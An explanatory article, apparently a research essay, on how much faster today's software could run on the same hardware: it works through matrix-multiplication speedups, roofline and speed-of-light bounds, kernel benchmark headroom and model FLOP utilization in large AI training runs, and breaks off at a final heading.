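# How much faster today's software could run, and what that means for AI progress

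## What performance slack is and what an estimate must hold fixed

Performance slack is the factor by which a computing task could run faster, or more cheaply, on the same hardware with the same quality of result. If a program takes ten seconds and the best possible program would take two, the slack is five. Most software has some slack, much of it by choice. Leiserson (2018), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, the opening lecture of an MIT course on writing fast software, describes how programmers trade speed for code that is easier to read, debug or move to another machine. Until about 2004, each generation of chips ran at a higher clock speed, so users hardly noticed the lost performance. Since then, much of the improvement has come from additional processor cores and wider arithmetic units, and a program gains little from these until somebody adapts it.

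The size of the gap matters for AI because a laboratory that doubles the efficiency of its software can do about as much as if it had doubled its number of chips. A software overhang is an efficiency gain that existing hardware would allow but nobody has yet achieved.

A user's request passes through several layers of software before it reaches the chip. The top layer is the application, such as a chatbot. It calls a framework such as PyTorch, which supplies ready-made operations for building and running neural networks. For each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, the framework launches a kernel, a small program that carries it out on a GPU or similar chip. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, which the chip executes. Any of these layers can waste time. The application may request the same computation twice, the framework may write an intermediate result to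 main memory and immediately read it back, and a kernel may leave the arithmetic units waiting for data.

An estimate of slack is a ratio of two times:

slack = current running time ÷ best achievable running time

The ratio is meaningful only if the task, the hardware and the quality of the result are the same in the numerator and denominator. The task includes the input size and whether the timing includes a cold start or only the steady running that follows. For a numerical program, quality includes precision. A vector instruction, which works on several numbers at once, can process twice as many 32-bit numbers as 64-bit ones, so switching to 32 bits often makes a program faster. But the answers then have fewer correct digits, so a ratio that compares the two versions combines a speedup with a loss of accuracy.

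### Four kinds of slack

The simplest kind of performance slack is slow code for a sound algorithm. The program does only the arithmetic it needs, but it fetches data or issues instructions inefficiently. A rewrite leaves the output unchanged, except perhaps for rounding in the last digits, so anyone can check the gain by timing both programs and comparing their outputs.

A better algorithm reaches the same exact answer with less work. The standard method multiplies two 2-by-2 matrices (square tables of numbers) with eight multiplications. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven multiplications but more additions, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication*. The method isn't worthwhile for matrices that small, but the entries of a matrix can themselves be matrices, so the saving repeats at every level. For n-by-n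 matrices, the number of multiplications falls from n³ to about n^2.81. With n = 4096, which is 2¹², twelve levels would leave (7/8)¹² of the multiplications, or about a fifth. The extra additions and data movement reduce the benefit, and practical programs stop after a few levels.

AI capability is harder to hold fixed. If a laboratory finds a training method that reaches an old model's test score with a third of the compute, the new model may still answer many individual questions differently. "The same quality" here means the same score on chosen tests, so the estimate's reliability depends on how well those tests measure capability.

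A chip can also sit idle while it waits for its next job or for results from a slower chip in the same cluster. Better scheduling recovers this time without changing the code that does the arithmetic.

Gains of different kinds multiply, but not always exactly. A twofold gain from better code and a threefold gain from a better algorithm make a sixfold gain only if the new algorithm suits the chip as well as the old one did. Idle hardware can also be counted twice. A program that uses one core of eighteen may finish nearly eighteen times sooner once it uses them all, but if other people's jobs were already keeping the other seventeen busy, the machine's owner has gained almost nothing.

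### Three comparison points

Nobody can measure the best achievable time directly, because a faster program may exist that no one has written. An estimate has to make do with three other figures. The baseline is the existing program against which people measure a speedup, and it may be a weak one, written with no thought for speed. The best known program is the fastest that anyone has produced for the same task. The theoretical limit is a time that the hardware could not beat, and its crudest version is the amount of arithmetic divided by the chip's peak rate. Since the best achievable time lies somewhere between the theoretical limit and the time of the best known program, the slack lies between two ratios:

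baseline ÷ best known ≤ slack ≤ baseline ÷ theoretical limit

A published speedup is normally the baseline's running time divided by the new program's, and the new program may not be the fastest known. The limit also depends on the algorithm. For example, a limit calculated for the standard method of multiplying matrices does not apply to Strassen's.

### A worked example: multiplying two matrices

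Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argue in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, a review in *Science*, that transistors cannot get much smaller, so further gains in computer performance will have to come from software, algorithms and hardware architecture. Their much-cited example multiplies two 4096-by-4096 matrices, and MIT lecturers teach it with slightly different timings. The figures below come from the lecture version in Schardl (2024), *Writing Fast Task-Parallel Code Using OpenCilk*, which gives the share of peak performance at every step and a total speedup of 53,292 times. The *Science* article's total is higher. Emery Berger, writing for SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, cites it as up to 60,000 times.

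Each entry of the result is a sum of 4096 products, so the whole job takes 2 × 4096³, or about 137 billion, floating-point operations (FLOP). The machine is a rented Amazon server with two nine-core Intel chips running at 2.9 GHz. Each core can complete 16 FLOP per clock cycle in 64-bit precision, so the peak rate is 2.9 billion × 18 × 16, or about 836 billion FLOP/s. At that rate the job would take 0.16 seconds.

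| Version | Time (s) | Gain over previous row | Gain over Python | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, three nested loops | 21,041.67 | – | 1 | 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387.32 | 8.8 | 9 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,155.77 | 2.1 | 18 | 0.014% |
| Loops in a different order | 177.68 | 6.5 | 118 | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimization switched on | 54.63 | 3.3 | 385 | 0.3% |
| Work spread over 18 cores | 3.04 | 18.0 | 6,921 | 5.4% |
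| Work cut into tiles | 1.79 | 1.7 | 11,772 | 9.2% |
| Recursive division instead of tiles | 1.30 | 1.4 | 16,197 | 12.6% |
| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 | 30,272 | 23.5% |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | 53,292 | 41.7% |
| Intel's Math Kernel Library | 0.41 | 0.97 | 51,497 | 40.1% |

The program in every row does the same 2³⁷ operations on the same machine. The gains come from better code for the same algorithm and from using idle cores.

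Python is slow here because an interpreter executes the program statement by statement as it runs. For a single multiplication, according to Algorithmica's *Programming Languages*, the interpreter determines that the matrix is a list, follows pointers to the row and then the element, looks up the element's type, and fetches the multiplication method for that type. The multiplication itself is a small part of the work. Java compiles the frequently run parts of a program into machine code during the run, and a C compiler translates the whole program beforehand.

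The next gain comes from reordering the program's three nested loops, which changes how it reads memory but not the answer. A processor fetches memory in blocks of 64 bytes, called cache lines, and keeps recently used lines in a small, fast memory, the cache. In the original order, successive steps read entries of the second matrix that lie 4096 elements apart, so each step needs a new line and uses only eight of its bytes. Swapping the two inner loops makes successive reads adjacent. In a simulator, the last-level cache miss rate fell from 7.7 to 1.0 percent. The slowest of the six possible orders took 3,057 seconds, longer than the Java program.

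Using all 18 cores made the program almost 18 times faster, but Schardl warns that code is rarely so easy to divide. Even here, the programmer has to pick the right loop to run in parallel. When Leiserson picked the innermost loop instead of the outermost, the program took 532 seconds, about ten times as long as on a single core.

Tiling reuses data while it is still in the cache. The looping program makes 16.8 million memory accesses to compute one full row of the result, while a 64-by-64 block with the same number of entries needs only 528,384. The recursive version repeatedly halves the matrices, so at some depth the pieces fit each level of cache, whatever its size. Vector instructions multiply and add several pairs of numbers at a time, and choosing them by hand nearly doubled the speed the compiler had reached on its own.

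### How much depends on the baseline

The measured speedup of 53,292 shows that code written without regard to the machine can waste more than 99.99 percent of its capacity. It doesn't measure the slack in how people actually multiply matrices, because hardly anyone who cares about speed writes this job as three Python loops. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), from the project behind a faster Python interpreter, repeats the comparison on 1500 by 1500 matrices and warns that a task so unsuited to Python "should give very exaggerated results". Standard Python took 512.6 seconds, plain C took 2.16, and NumPy, the library Python programmers ordinarily use for numerical work, took 0.171. Calling NumPy was therefore about 3,000 times faster than running the loops in standard Python, and nearly 13 times faster than running them in plain C.

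The last two rows of the MIT table illustrate the same point. The hand-tuned program is ahead of Intel's library by about 3 percent, but that lead came from how the lecturers timed the programs. Each time in the table is the best of five runs, and each run multiplied the matrices once. Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, had the programs multiply many times within a run and found that the first call is slower than later ones. Taking the best of five runs could not reveal this, because each run contained only a first call. On repeated calls the library took about 0.30 seconds, while the hand-tuned program still took about 0.39. The library was therefore the fastest known program all along, at about 55 percent of peak.

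The best known time is 0.30 seconds and the theoretical limit is 0.16 seconds, which gives each starting point the following range of possible slack.

| Baseline | Slack against the best known program | Slack against the theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Python loops | 70,000 | 128,000 |
| Plain C | 3,900 | 7,000 |
| Optimized C on one core | 180 | 330 |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 1.3 | 2.4 |
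| Intel's library | 1 | 1.8 |

Software that already calls the library can run at most 1.8 times faster on this machine without changing the algorithm or accepting lower precision. AI frameworks use tuned libraries like this one for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. An estimate of the speedup left in that operation should therefore start from the bottom row. Starting from the top row would make the estimate too high by more than four orders of magnitude.

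The upper rows still matter for some software. A library helps only with the operations it contains, and SIGARCH's Berger points out that the advantage vanishes once data and program logic move back into Python. Plenty of software has no equivalent of Intel's library. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* accordingly forecasts that gains from software will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and will suffer from diminishing returns.

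Slack also changes when the hardware does, even if the program stays the same. Schardl's 2023 lecture moved the example to a newer server with 48 cores and a peak of 4,608 billion FLOP/s, five and a half times the old server's peak. The running time of the recursive program without vector instructions fell from 1.30 seconds to 1.09, so its share of peak fell from 12.6 percent to 2.7 percent. A new hand-written version took 0.052 seconds. Measured against the best known program for each machine, the recursive program's slack grew from a factor of about 4 to about 21. Which program was fastest also depended on how many cores were used. On all 48 cores, the new hand-written version was faster than Intel's library (0.052 seconds versus 0.061), but on the 24 cores of a single chip, the library was faster (0.082 seconds versus 0.092).

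## Calculating the shortest possible running time on given hardware

The 0.16-second limit for the matrix multiplication counts only arithmetic. A chip also has to fetch numbers from main memory and write results back, and for many operations in a neural network this takes longer than the arithmetic. A better limit includes both:

running time ≥ the larger of (FLOPs ÷ peak arithmetic rate) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

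Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can pass between main memory and the chip. The formula takes the larger of the two times, not their sum, because a chip can work on some numbers while it fetches the next ones. Engineers call this the roofline model, after *Roofline* by Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), and the resulting time the speed-of-light bound. A program that computes and moves data at full rate, but never does both at once, takes the sum of the two times, which is at most twice the bound (*How To Scale Your Model*, Google DeepMind, 2025).

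Memory transfers do not raise the 0.16-second limit for the two 4096-by-4096 matrices. If each entry of the two matrices and their product crosses between memory and chip once, the program moves 403 MB. Moving that much in 0.16 seconds takes about 2.5 GB per second, which any modern server can manage.

### Arithmetic intensity and the ridge point

A task's arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOPs it performs per byte it moves between the caches and main memory. ATPESC (2026), Argonne National Laboratory's course on supercomputing, warns that the number of bytes moved can be very different from the number the program requests. Dividing a chip's peak arithmetic rate by its memory bandwidth gives the intensity at which arithmetic and memory transfers take equal time, called the ridge point. Memory bandwidth limits tasks below the ridge point, and arithmetic speed limits those above it.

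Ridge points have risen a great deal. Williams and his co-authors used a computer with two dual-core AMD chips, which together could do 17.6 billion FLOP/s and read 15 billion bytes per second, so its ridge point was about 1. A pair of the four-core successors had four times the arithmetic rate but the same memory bandwidth, which raised the ridge point to 4.4. NVIDIA's H100, a data-center GPU, can do 989 trillion FLOP/s (TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so its ridge point is about 295.

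Many operations fall far below that. The dot product of two long lists of 16-bit numbers has an intensity of one half, however long the lists are. A neural network's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and multiplying by a large matrix of them has an intensity roughly equal to the number of tokens (words or word fragments) the chip handles at once. An 8192-by-8192 matrix of 16-bit weights occupies 134 MB, which the H100 takes 40 microseconds to read. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.14 microseconds. With about 300 tokens, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, so the chip can process all 300 in nearly the same time as one.

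Lockwood's *Peak FLOPS* calculates the H100's peak rate by multiplying its 528 matrix units by 1,024 FLOPs per clock cycle and 1.83 billion cycles per second. NVIDIA's datasheet lists twice that rate, marked with an asterisk, because it assumes a pattern of zeros in the data that lets the chip skip half of the multiplications. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page tells users to halve the starred values for ordinary data. Using the starred values without halving them would overstate how much faster arithmetic-limited code could run by a factor of two.

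### A worked example with two layers

*SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA tool that calculates speed-of-light bounds from a program's source code. Its example is a network small enough to check by hand. The input is a 256-by-256 matrix. The first layer multiplies it by a 256-by-512 weight matrix and adds 512 constants, and the second multiplies the result by a 512-by-64 matrix.

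A matrix multiplication needs two FLOPs, a multiplication and an addition, for each combination of row, column and summed position. The first layer therefore takes 2 × 256 × 256 × 512, or 67.1 million FLOPs. The second takes 2 × 256 × 512 × 64, or 16.8 million, for a total of 83.9 million.

If the chip runs the layers separately, the first layer reads 65,536 inputs, 131,072 weights and 512 constants, and writes 131,072 intermediate results. The second reads those results back along with 32,768 weights, and writes 16,384 outputs. The total traffic is 508,416 numbers, or 2.03 MB at four bytes each. Fusion joins the two layers into one kernel and keeps the intermediate results on the chip. This removes one write and one read for each of the 131,072 intermediate results, which reduces the traffic to 0.99 MB.

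The example uses the PCIe version of the H100, which is slower than the version above and has a bandwidth of 2 trillion bytes per second. At that rate, moving the data takes 1.02 microseconds without fusion and 0.49 with it. Huang, Damani and colleagues give bounds of 1.00 and 0.82 microseconds, and conclude that fusion shifts the limit from memory to arithmetic. Their first figure matches the datasheet, apart from rounding, but doing 83.9 million FLOPs in 0.82 microseconds implies a peak of about 102 TFLOP/s, which the datasheet doesn't list for this chip.

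The implied rate is twice the 51 TFLOP/s that the datasheet gives for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A mix-up of units would explain this. According to NVIDIA's *SOL (Speed-of-Light) Performance Models Guide*, the tool counts multiply-adds, each worth two FLOPs, and dividing 41.9 million multiply-adds by 51 trillion FLOPs per second gives 0.82 microseconds. Alternatively, the calculation may have used the rate for 16-bit arithmetic outside the matrix units, which is double the 32-bit rate in NVIDIA's preliminary specifications. But the traffic figures are based on four bytes per number, and 16-bit numbers occupy only two.

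The choice of rate changes the conclusion. The table gives bounds recalculated from the datasheet, with the starred rates halved. In the TF32 format, the matrix units round 32-bit inputs to fewer digits before multiplying them.

| Arithmetic | Peak rate (TFLOP/s) | Arithmetic time (µs) | Bound without fusion (µs) | Bound with fusion (µs) | Gain from fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit | 51 | 1.64 | 1.68 | 1.64 | 1.02 |
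| Rate implied by the paper | 102 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| TF32 matrix units | 378 | 0.22 | 1.02 | 0.49 | 2.1 |
| 16-bit matrix units, two-byte numbers | 756 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 2.1 |

Fusion raises the network's arithmetic intensity from 41 to 85 FLOPs per byte. At 102 TFLOP/s the ridge point is 51, between those two values, so fusion moves the limit from memory to arithmetic. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic the ridge point is about 26, so arithmetic is already the main limit before fusion, and fusion gains almost nothing. On the TF32 matrix units the ridge point is 189, so memory remains the limit even after fusion. A program that moves from the first row to the third may run more than three times faster, but some of that gain comes from lower precision.

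### Three versions of the bound

SOLAR calculates three bounds for each program, which differ only in how they count the traffic.

The unfused bound is the sum of the bounds for each operation, calculated separately as in the first count above. It applies only to programs that run the operations one at a time, so a fused program can be faster. NVIDIA's guide describes a shortcut in the tool's code, which adds up all the arithmetic and all the traffic first and then takes the larger of the two total times. This can only lower the bound. In the first row of the table, it would give 1.64 microseconds instead of 1.68.

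The fused bound leaves out the traffic for intermediate results wherever the tool finds that neighboring operations could share data on the chip. Writing the fused program can be much harder than calculating its bound. One example is FlashAttention, a fused kernel for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each token to the others. *FlashAttention on a Napkin* (2024) puts the kernel's throughput at six times that of standard PyTorch. But FlashAttention's developers had to derive the method by hand, and they needed three versions over three years to make full use of the H100's generation of chips.

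Both bounds assume that, within an operation, the chip reads each number from main memory only once. This requires enough on-chip memory to hold each number until its last use. The two-layer network easily meets this condition, since its 0.99 MB fits in the H100's 50 MB cache. Larger operations often don't, so the chip has to read some numbers again.

The cache-aware bound includes these repeated reads. For n-by-n matrices too large for the cache, *Automated Derivation of Parametric Data Movement Lower Bounds for Affine Programs* (2019) gives a minimum traffic of n³ numbers for plain loops in any order. Tiling reduces this to about 2n³/√S, where S is the number of entries that fit in the cache. With n = 4096 and a cache of about a million 64-bit numbers (8 MB), plain loops move 550 GB and tiled ones about 1.1 GB. To finish in 0.16 seconds, the plain loops would need a memory bandwidth of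 more than 3 trillion bytes per second. The fastest version of the H100 has that much, but a server's processor has far less.

SOLAR takes its cache-aware bounds from Orojenesis, a method that Huang, Tsai and colleagues developed in *Mind the Gap* (2024) for operations on matrices and similar arrays. They simplify the chip to one on-chip memory and one main memory, then go through every way of cutting the operation into tiles and ordering the loops. For each arrangement, they calculate how much on-chip memory it needs and how much traffic it causes between the two memories. The least traffic for each on-chip memory size forms a curve that no program for the same operation can beat.

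To work out one point on that curve, suppose a program calculates the 4096-by-4096 product in tiles of 1024 by 1024 and keeps each tile on the chip until it is finished. It needs room on the chip for slightly over a million numbers. It reads both input matrices four times and writes the result once, so it moves nine matrices' worth of data instead of the three in the simple count. With tiles of 512 by 512, it needs a quarter of the room but moves seventeen matrices' worth.

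Huang, Tsai and colleagues measured a matrix multiplication of about this size on NVIDIA's A100, the predecessor of the H100, and found that traffic to main memory was 6.5 times the simple minimum. They attribute the excess partly to the chip's limited cache and partly to an inefficient arrangement of the work, and only the second part counts as slack. Limited cache can also put the fused bound out of reach. For a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights, they found that fusion could reduce traffic by a factor of up to 5.6, but only with 320 MB of on-chip memory, more than six times the size of the H100's cache. Fusion can also increase traffic, because the fused operations have to use compatible tiles.

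### Headroom in real programs

Headroom is the measured running time divided by the lower bound, so the slack can't exceed it unless the method or precision changes.

Calculating the bound by hand is impractical for hundreds of programs, and asking a language model for the answer is unreliable. Huang, Damani and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 on KernelBench, a set of test problems for people and AI systems that write GPU code. Claude gave the right answer for 83 percent of 270 problems but for only 38 percent of those built from parts of larger models, and almost half of its wrong answers were off by more than a factor of ten. In SOLAR, a language model only translates the program into simple loops. SOLAR then runs the translation, compares its output with the original program's, and counts operations and bytes by fixed rules. A wrong translation can still pass if the test inputs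 don't expose the error, but no measured running time was below the bound SOLAR calculated.

The researchers then timed the KernelBench problems on an H100, both in ordinary PyTorch, which carries out operations one by one, and with PyTorch's compiler, which fuses some operations automatically. The table gives geometric means.

| KernelBench level | Problems | Ordinary PyTorch ÷ fused bound | Compiled PyTorch ÷ fused bound | Ordinary PyTorch ÷ cache-aware bound |
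|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: single operations | 100 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 2: short sequences of operations | 100 | 21.6 | 14.3 | 10.5 |
| 3: parts of models | 50 | 54.6 | 47.7 | – |
| 4: whole models | 20 | 10.2 | 4.8 | – |

Accounting for cache size in the bound removes more than half of the apparent headroom for single operations. The remaining factor of 1.9 is close to the 1.8 left for Intel's matrix library in the previous section. Such a small factor is plausible because many single operations in PyTorch already run as tuned library kernels.

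Longer sequences of operations have much more headroom, and the larger part of it comes from fusion. On level 3, the headroom is 54.6 under the fused bound, which is 7.8 times the headroom under the unfused one. The remaining factor of about 7 lies within the individual operations. However, the 54.6 assumes an unlimited cache, and on level 2 a realistic cache halved the figure. The compiler removed little of the headroom on level 3, but on whole models, where it already fuses a lot, it cut the headroom from 10.2 to 4.8. For programs that people have already compiled, 4.8 is therefore the better starting point.

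The doubt about the peak rate in the worked example may affect these figures too. If the KernelBench bounds also assume 102 TFLOP/s, they overstate the headroom of arithmetic-limited problems by up to a factor of 2 for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and understate it by up to a factor of 3.7 for TF32. The headroom of problems limited by memory at both rates would not change.

KernelBench also includes older networks that few companies still run. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) takes 235 problems from 124 current AI models, most with about 16 input sizes typical of real use, and targets a newer NVIDIA chip, the B200. Huang, Damani and colleagues calculated bounds for all 3,957 combinations of problem and input size. They compared these bounds with the best running times achieved so far, rather than with ordinary PyTorch, and still found a mean headroom of 11.0 for single operations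 and 10.2 for sequences. The mean was 18.8 for kernels from systems that serve language models, and 35.8 for kernels that use very low-precision numbers.

Those are large factors for programs that had already been optimized, but "best achieved" may be a weak standard. The benchmark's own optimized programs come from AI agents that could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages. If the comparison uses their times, kernels written directly for the chip might already be closer to the bound.

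The benchmark also shows that a program's speedup is a poor guide to how much faster it could still run. Lin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.10 between each optimized program's speedup over PyTorch and its remaining distance from the bound. Some programs were ten times faster than before but still more than ten times slower than the bound.

### Headroom that nobody can recover

Part of the headroom exists only because the formula is incomplete. For example, it has no term for the time needed to start a kernel on a GPU, which is usually a few microseconds. The two-layer network's bounds are all below 1.7 microseconds, so starting the kernel would take longer than the calculation. A measurement might therefore show several-fold headroom even where a perfect kernel would save very little time. Launch delays probably inflate the figures for the smaller benchmark problems, although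 nobody has measured their effect separately.

The peak rate is also hard to sustain. *How To Scale Your Model* puts the practical maximum on an H100 at around 80 to 85 percent of the official figure, so even an excellent kernel limited by arithmetic has a headroom of about 1.2. Heat and power limits can slow the clock further. Lockwood calculates that an H100 running at 1.5 billion cycles per second instead of 1.83 billion has a peak of 811 TFLOP/s instead of 989, so a bound based on the official rate would be 18 percent too short. To avoid this error, Lin and colleagues fix the B200's clock at 1.5 billion cycles per second and calculate the bound for that speed.

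Some tasks cannot use all of a chip's arithmetic units. The official peak rate usually assumes equal numbers of multiplications and additions. In *Roofline*, an unbalanced mix lowered the attainable rate of a computer with two dual-core AMD chips from 17.6 to 8.8 billion FLOP/s. If the task itself requires that imbalance, better software cannot recover the lost half.

### How a program can beat the bound

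SOLAR can also overestimate the shortest possible running time, because it bases its estimate on the arithmetic in the source code, and a programmer may find a method that needs less.

The order of multiplication is a simple case. A program that multiplies three matrices A, B and C gets the same result, apart from rounding, whether it calculates AB or BC first, but one order can take many more operations than the other. Huang, Damani and colleagues counted the operations for a chain of four arrays in the attention method of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Of the five possible orders, the least efficient took 22 times as many FLOPs as the most efficient, and going from left to right took 2.04 times as many as the most efficient.

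Their own two-layer network has the same weakness. Multiplying the two weight matrices together first takes 16.8 million FLOPs, and applying the combined matrix to the input takes 8.4 million, for a total of 25.2 million instead of 83.9 million. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the bound falls from 1.64 microseconds to 0.49, even though the network computes the same function.

In a finished model the weights no longer change, so a programmer can calculate the combined matrix once and store it. Each run then needs only 8.4 million FLOPs and 0.39 MB of traffic, and the bound falls to 0.20 microseconds, about an eighth of the original. SOLAR cannot find this shortcut because it analyzes only the shapes of the arrays, not their values. For the same reason, it misses shortcuts for data with many zeros or repeated entries.

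Data left in the cache can also make a program appear to beat the bound. The memory term assumes that all inputs start in main memory, but if someone times a small program repeatedly, its inputs may still be on the chip from the previous run, so Lin and colleagues clear the cache before every timed run.

A limit for every possible method would require a mathematical proof about the problem itself, which is much harder to obtain. But for a fixed method, the roofline calculation can rule out some goals. One of the models that Huang, Damani and colleagues analyzed is pi0, a robot-control model with 3 billion weights. Even with four-bit numbers and full fusion, each run on NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots, has to move at least 3.5 GB at a bandwidth of 273 GB per second. That takes 12.8 milliseconds, so the robot can run the model at most 78 times per second, but the target for fast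 motor control is 500. No rewrite of the same calculation can reach that target. Engineers would need either 6.4 times the memory bandwidth or a model that moves less data.

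## Measuring how much of the hardware real systems use

The benchmarks in the previous section time one program on one chip. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and the chips spend part of that time exchanging data, waiting for one another or restarting after a failure. Engineers usually measure the efficiency of a run by its model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' peak arithmetic rate that goes into the computation the model needs:

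MFU = (tokens per second × FLOPs per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

The FLOPs per token depend mainly on the size of the model. When a token passes through the network, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N weights needs 2N FLOPs. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the total is 6N. Attention adds 12 × layers × width × text length, according to *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023). For Meta's Llama 3 405B, with 405 billion weights and texts of 8,192 tokens, that is about 8 percent more. Some programs save memory by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them, and MFU doesn't count the repeated work.

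### A worked example: training Beam

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives all the necessary figures. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many blocks of weights (the experts) and sends each token through only a few of them. It has 501 billion weights but uses only 23.4 billion for each token, so N is 23.4 billion. Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens in 21.9 days, using 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs with a 16-bit peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s each.

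That works out to 12.6 million tokens per second, or about 2,050 per GPU. Each token takes about 140 billion FLOPs (6 × 23.4 billion), so each GPU did about 287 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic, which is 12.8 percent of its peak.

Reflection reports 21 percent, but only for steady running. After a restart, the run took a while to regain full speed, which lowered the average over all training steps to 18 percent. Only 77 percent of the 21.9 days went into steps that contributed to the final model, a share that engineers call goodput. Multiplying 18 percent by 0.77 gives 13.9 percent, about one point more than the calculation above, and Reflection's figures don't explain that difference.

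### Published figures

Few companies publish the MFU of their training runs, and recent figures vary widely. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training MFU averaged about 20 percent over two weeks in a review of NVIDIA's internal clusters. The paper gives 35 to 50 percent as the healthy range. In a separate sample of 608 training jobs from 2025, the mean was 25 percent. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of how filtering training data affects a model's dangerous knowledge, reports 56 percent on a much smaller cluster.

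Two papers from 2024 show how much of the hardware companies used on the previous generations of chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes Meta's largest training run, and *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues) describes the training system of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The last column of the table is 1 ÷ MFU, the most that a run could speed up while doing the same arithmetic.

| Training run | Year of report | Chips | MFU | Largest possible gain |
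|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, steady running | 2026 | 6,144 GB300 | 21% | 4.8 |
| Beam, later training on texts of up to 512,000 tokens | 2026 | – | 7.7% | 13 |
| NVIDIA's internal clusters, mean | 2026 | – | about 20% | 5 |
| 608 jobs by an NVIDIA research group, mean | 2026 | 8 to 5,888 H100 | 25% | 4 |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 2025 | 128 H100 | 56% | 1.8 |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 8,192 H100 | 43% | 2.3 |
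| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 16,384 H100 | 41% | 2.4 |
| MegaScale, model with 175 billion weights | 2024 | 12,288 | 55% | 1.8 |

Beam's MFU is half that of Llama 3, but each of its GPUs did slightly more useful work per second. A GB300 at 21 percent of its peak does about 470 TFLOP/s, while Meta's H100s did 400 to 430. The GB300's peak is 2.3 times the H100's, but the rest of the system did not speed up as much. A mixture-of-experts model also needs extra communication, because each token has to travel to the GPUs that hold its experts.

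A benchmark from NVIDIA suggests that better software can raise Beam's rate considerably. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 1,233 TFLOP/s per GB300, 2.6 times Beam's rate, for DeepSeek-V3, another mixture-of-experts model. But the benchmark used 8-bit arithmetic, which has twice the peak rate, and forced tokens to be spread evenly across the experts, which doesn't happen with real training data.

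### Where the rest of the capacity goes

Communication between GPUs takes a large share. A single GPU can't hold a model of this size, so engineers put different layers, or different parts of the same matrix, on different GPUs. They also have whole groups of GPUs process different texts and then combine the results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that 10 to 15 percent is lost to exchanging weights and their updates on 64 GPUs, and another 15 to 25 percent to idle time when the layers are divided among four GPUs. The GPUs with the later layers sit idle at the start of each training step, until the first results reach them, and again at the end, because they finish before the others.

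Engineers shorten these gaps by cutting the data for each step into small batches that follow one another through the layers. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the idle time relative to the useful time is

(stages − 1) ÷ (chunks of layers per GPU × number of small batches)

With four stages, one chunk per GPU and 16 small batches, this is 3/16, or 19 percent. Giving each GPU two separate chunks of layers halves it. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs but kept the same number of tokens per step, each group of GPUs had less data to process per step, and MFU fell from 43 to 41 percent.

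Communication adds little time if the chip can do arithmetic while it happens. In Beam's training, a kernel that rescales numbers between layers occupied so much of the GPU that communication had to wait for it to finish. Reflection replaced it with a kernel that left enough of the GPU free for the two to run at once, and each training step took 10 percent less time.

Memory traffic accounts for another part of the loss. Pedersen and colleagues note that matrix multiplications make up 99.8 percent of the FLOPs in a typical transformer layer. The remaining operations, such as the rescaling between layers, do very little arithmetic per byte of data moved, so they take a larger share of the time than of the FLOPs.

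Heat and power limits slow the clock as well. When Pedersen and colleagues had an H100 multiply large matrices continuously, it averaged 1.35 billion cycles per second instead of the official 1.83 billion, so even a perfect program would have reached only 74 percent of the peak.

Simple mistakes can lower utilization more than any of this. One NVIDIA team was training a robot-control model on 256 GPUs with a debugging option switched on, which made PyTorch run a slow check through the CPUs at every exchange of data. Removing the option raised utilization by a factor of 2.5.

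Failures matter more as clusters grow, because one faulty GPU can stop all the others. Beam's run had 103 recoveries, or about one every five hours. The median restart took 9.7 minutes, and the run then took another 50 minutes to get back to 95 percent of its normal speed. For the last fifth of the steps, Reflection made several fixes together, such as better fault detection and a different schedule for saving progress. Goodput rose from 73 to 92 percent, which alone made training about 1.26 times faster.

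Other companies lost less time. Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days but kept effective training time above 90 percent. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), ByteDance reached 97 percent over three months on 9,600 GPUs. Early runs could lose far more time. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) mentions one that should have taken about 25 days at its measured MFU but took about 57.

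Chips can also sit idle before a job starts. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) measures the efficiency of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, by multiplying three shares: the share of time in which a job has all the chips it needs, the share of that time in which it makes lasting progress, and the share of its ideal speed that it then reaches. The first share was above 95 percent for jobs of every size, so better scheduling could gain at most about 5 percent on those chips.

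### What an MFU figure bounds

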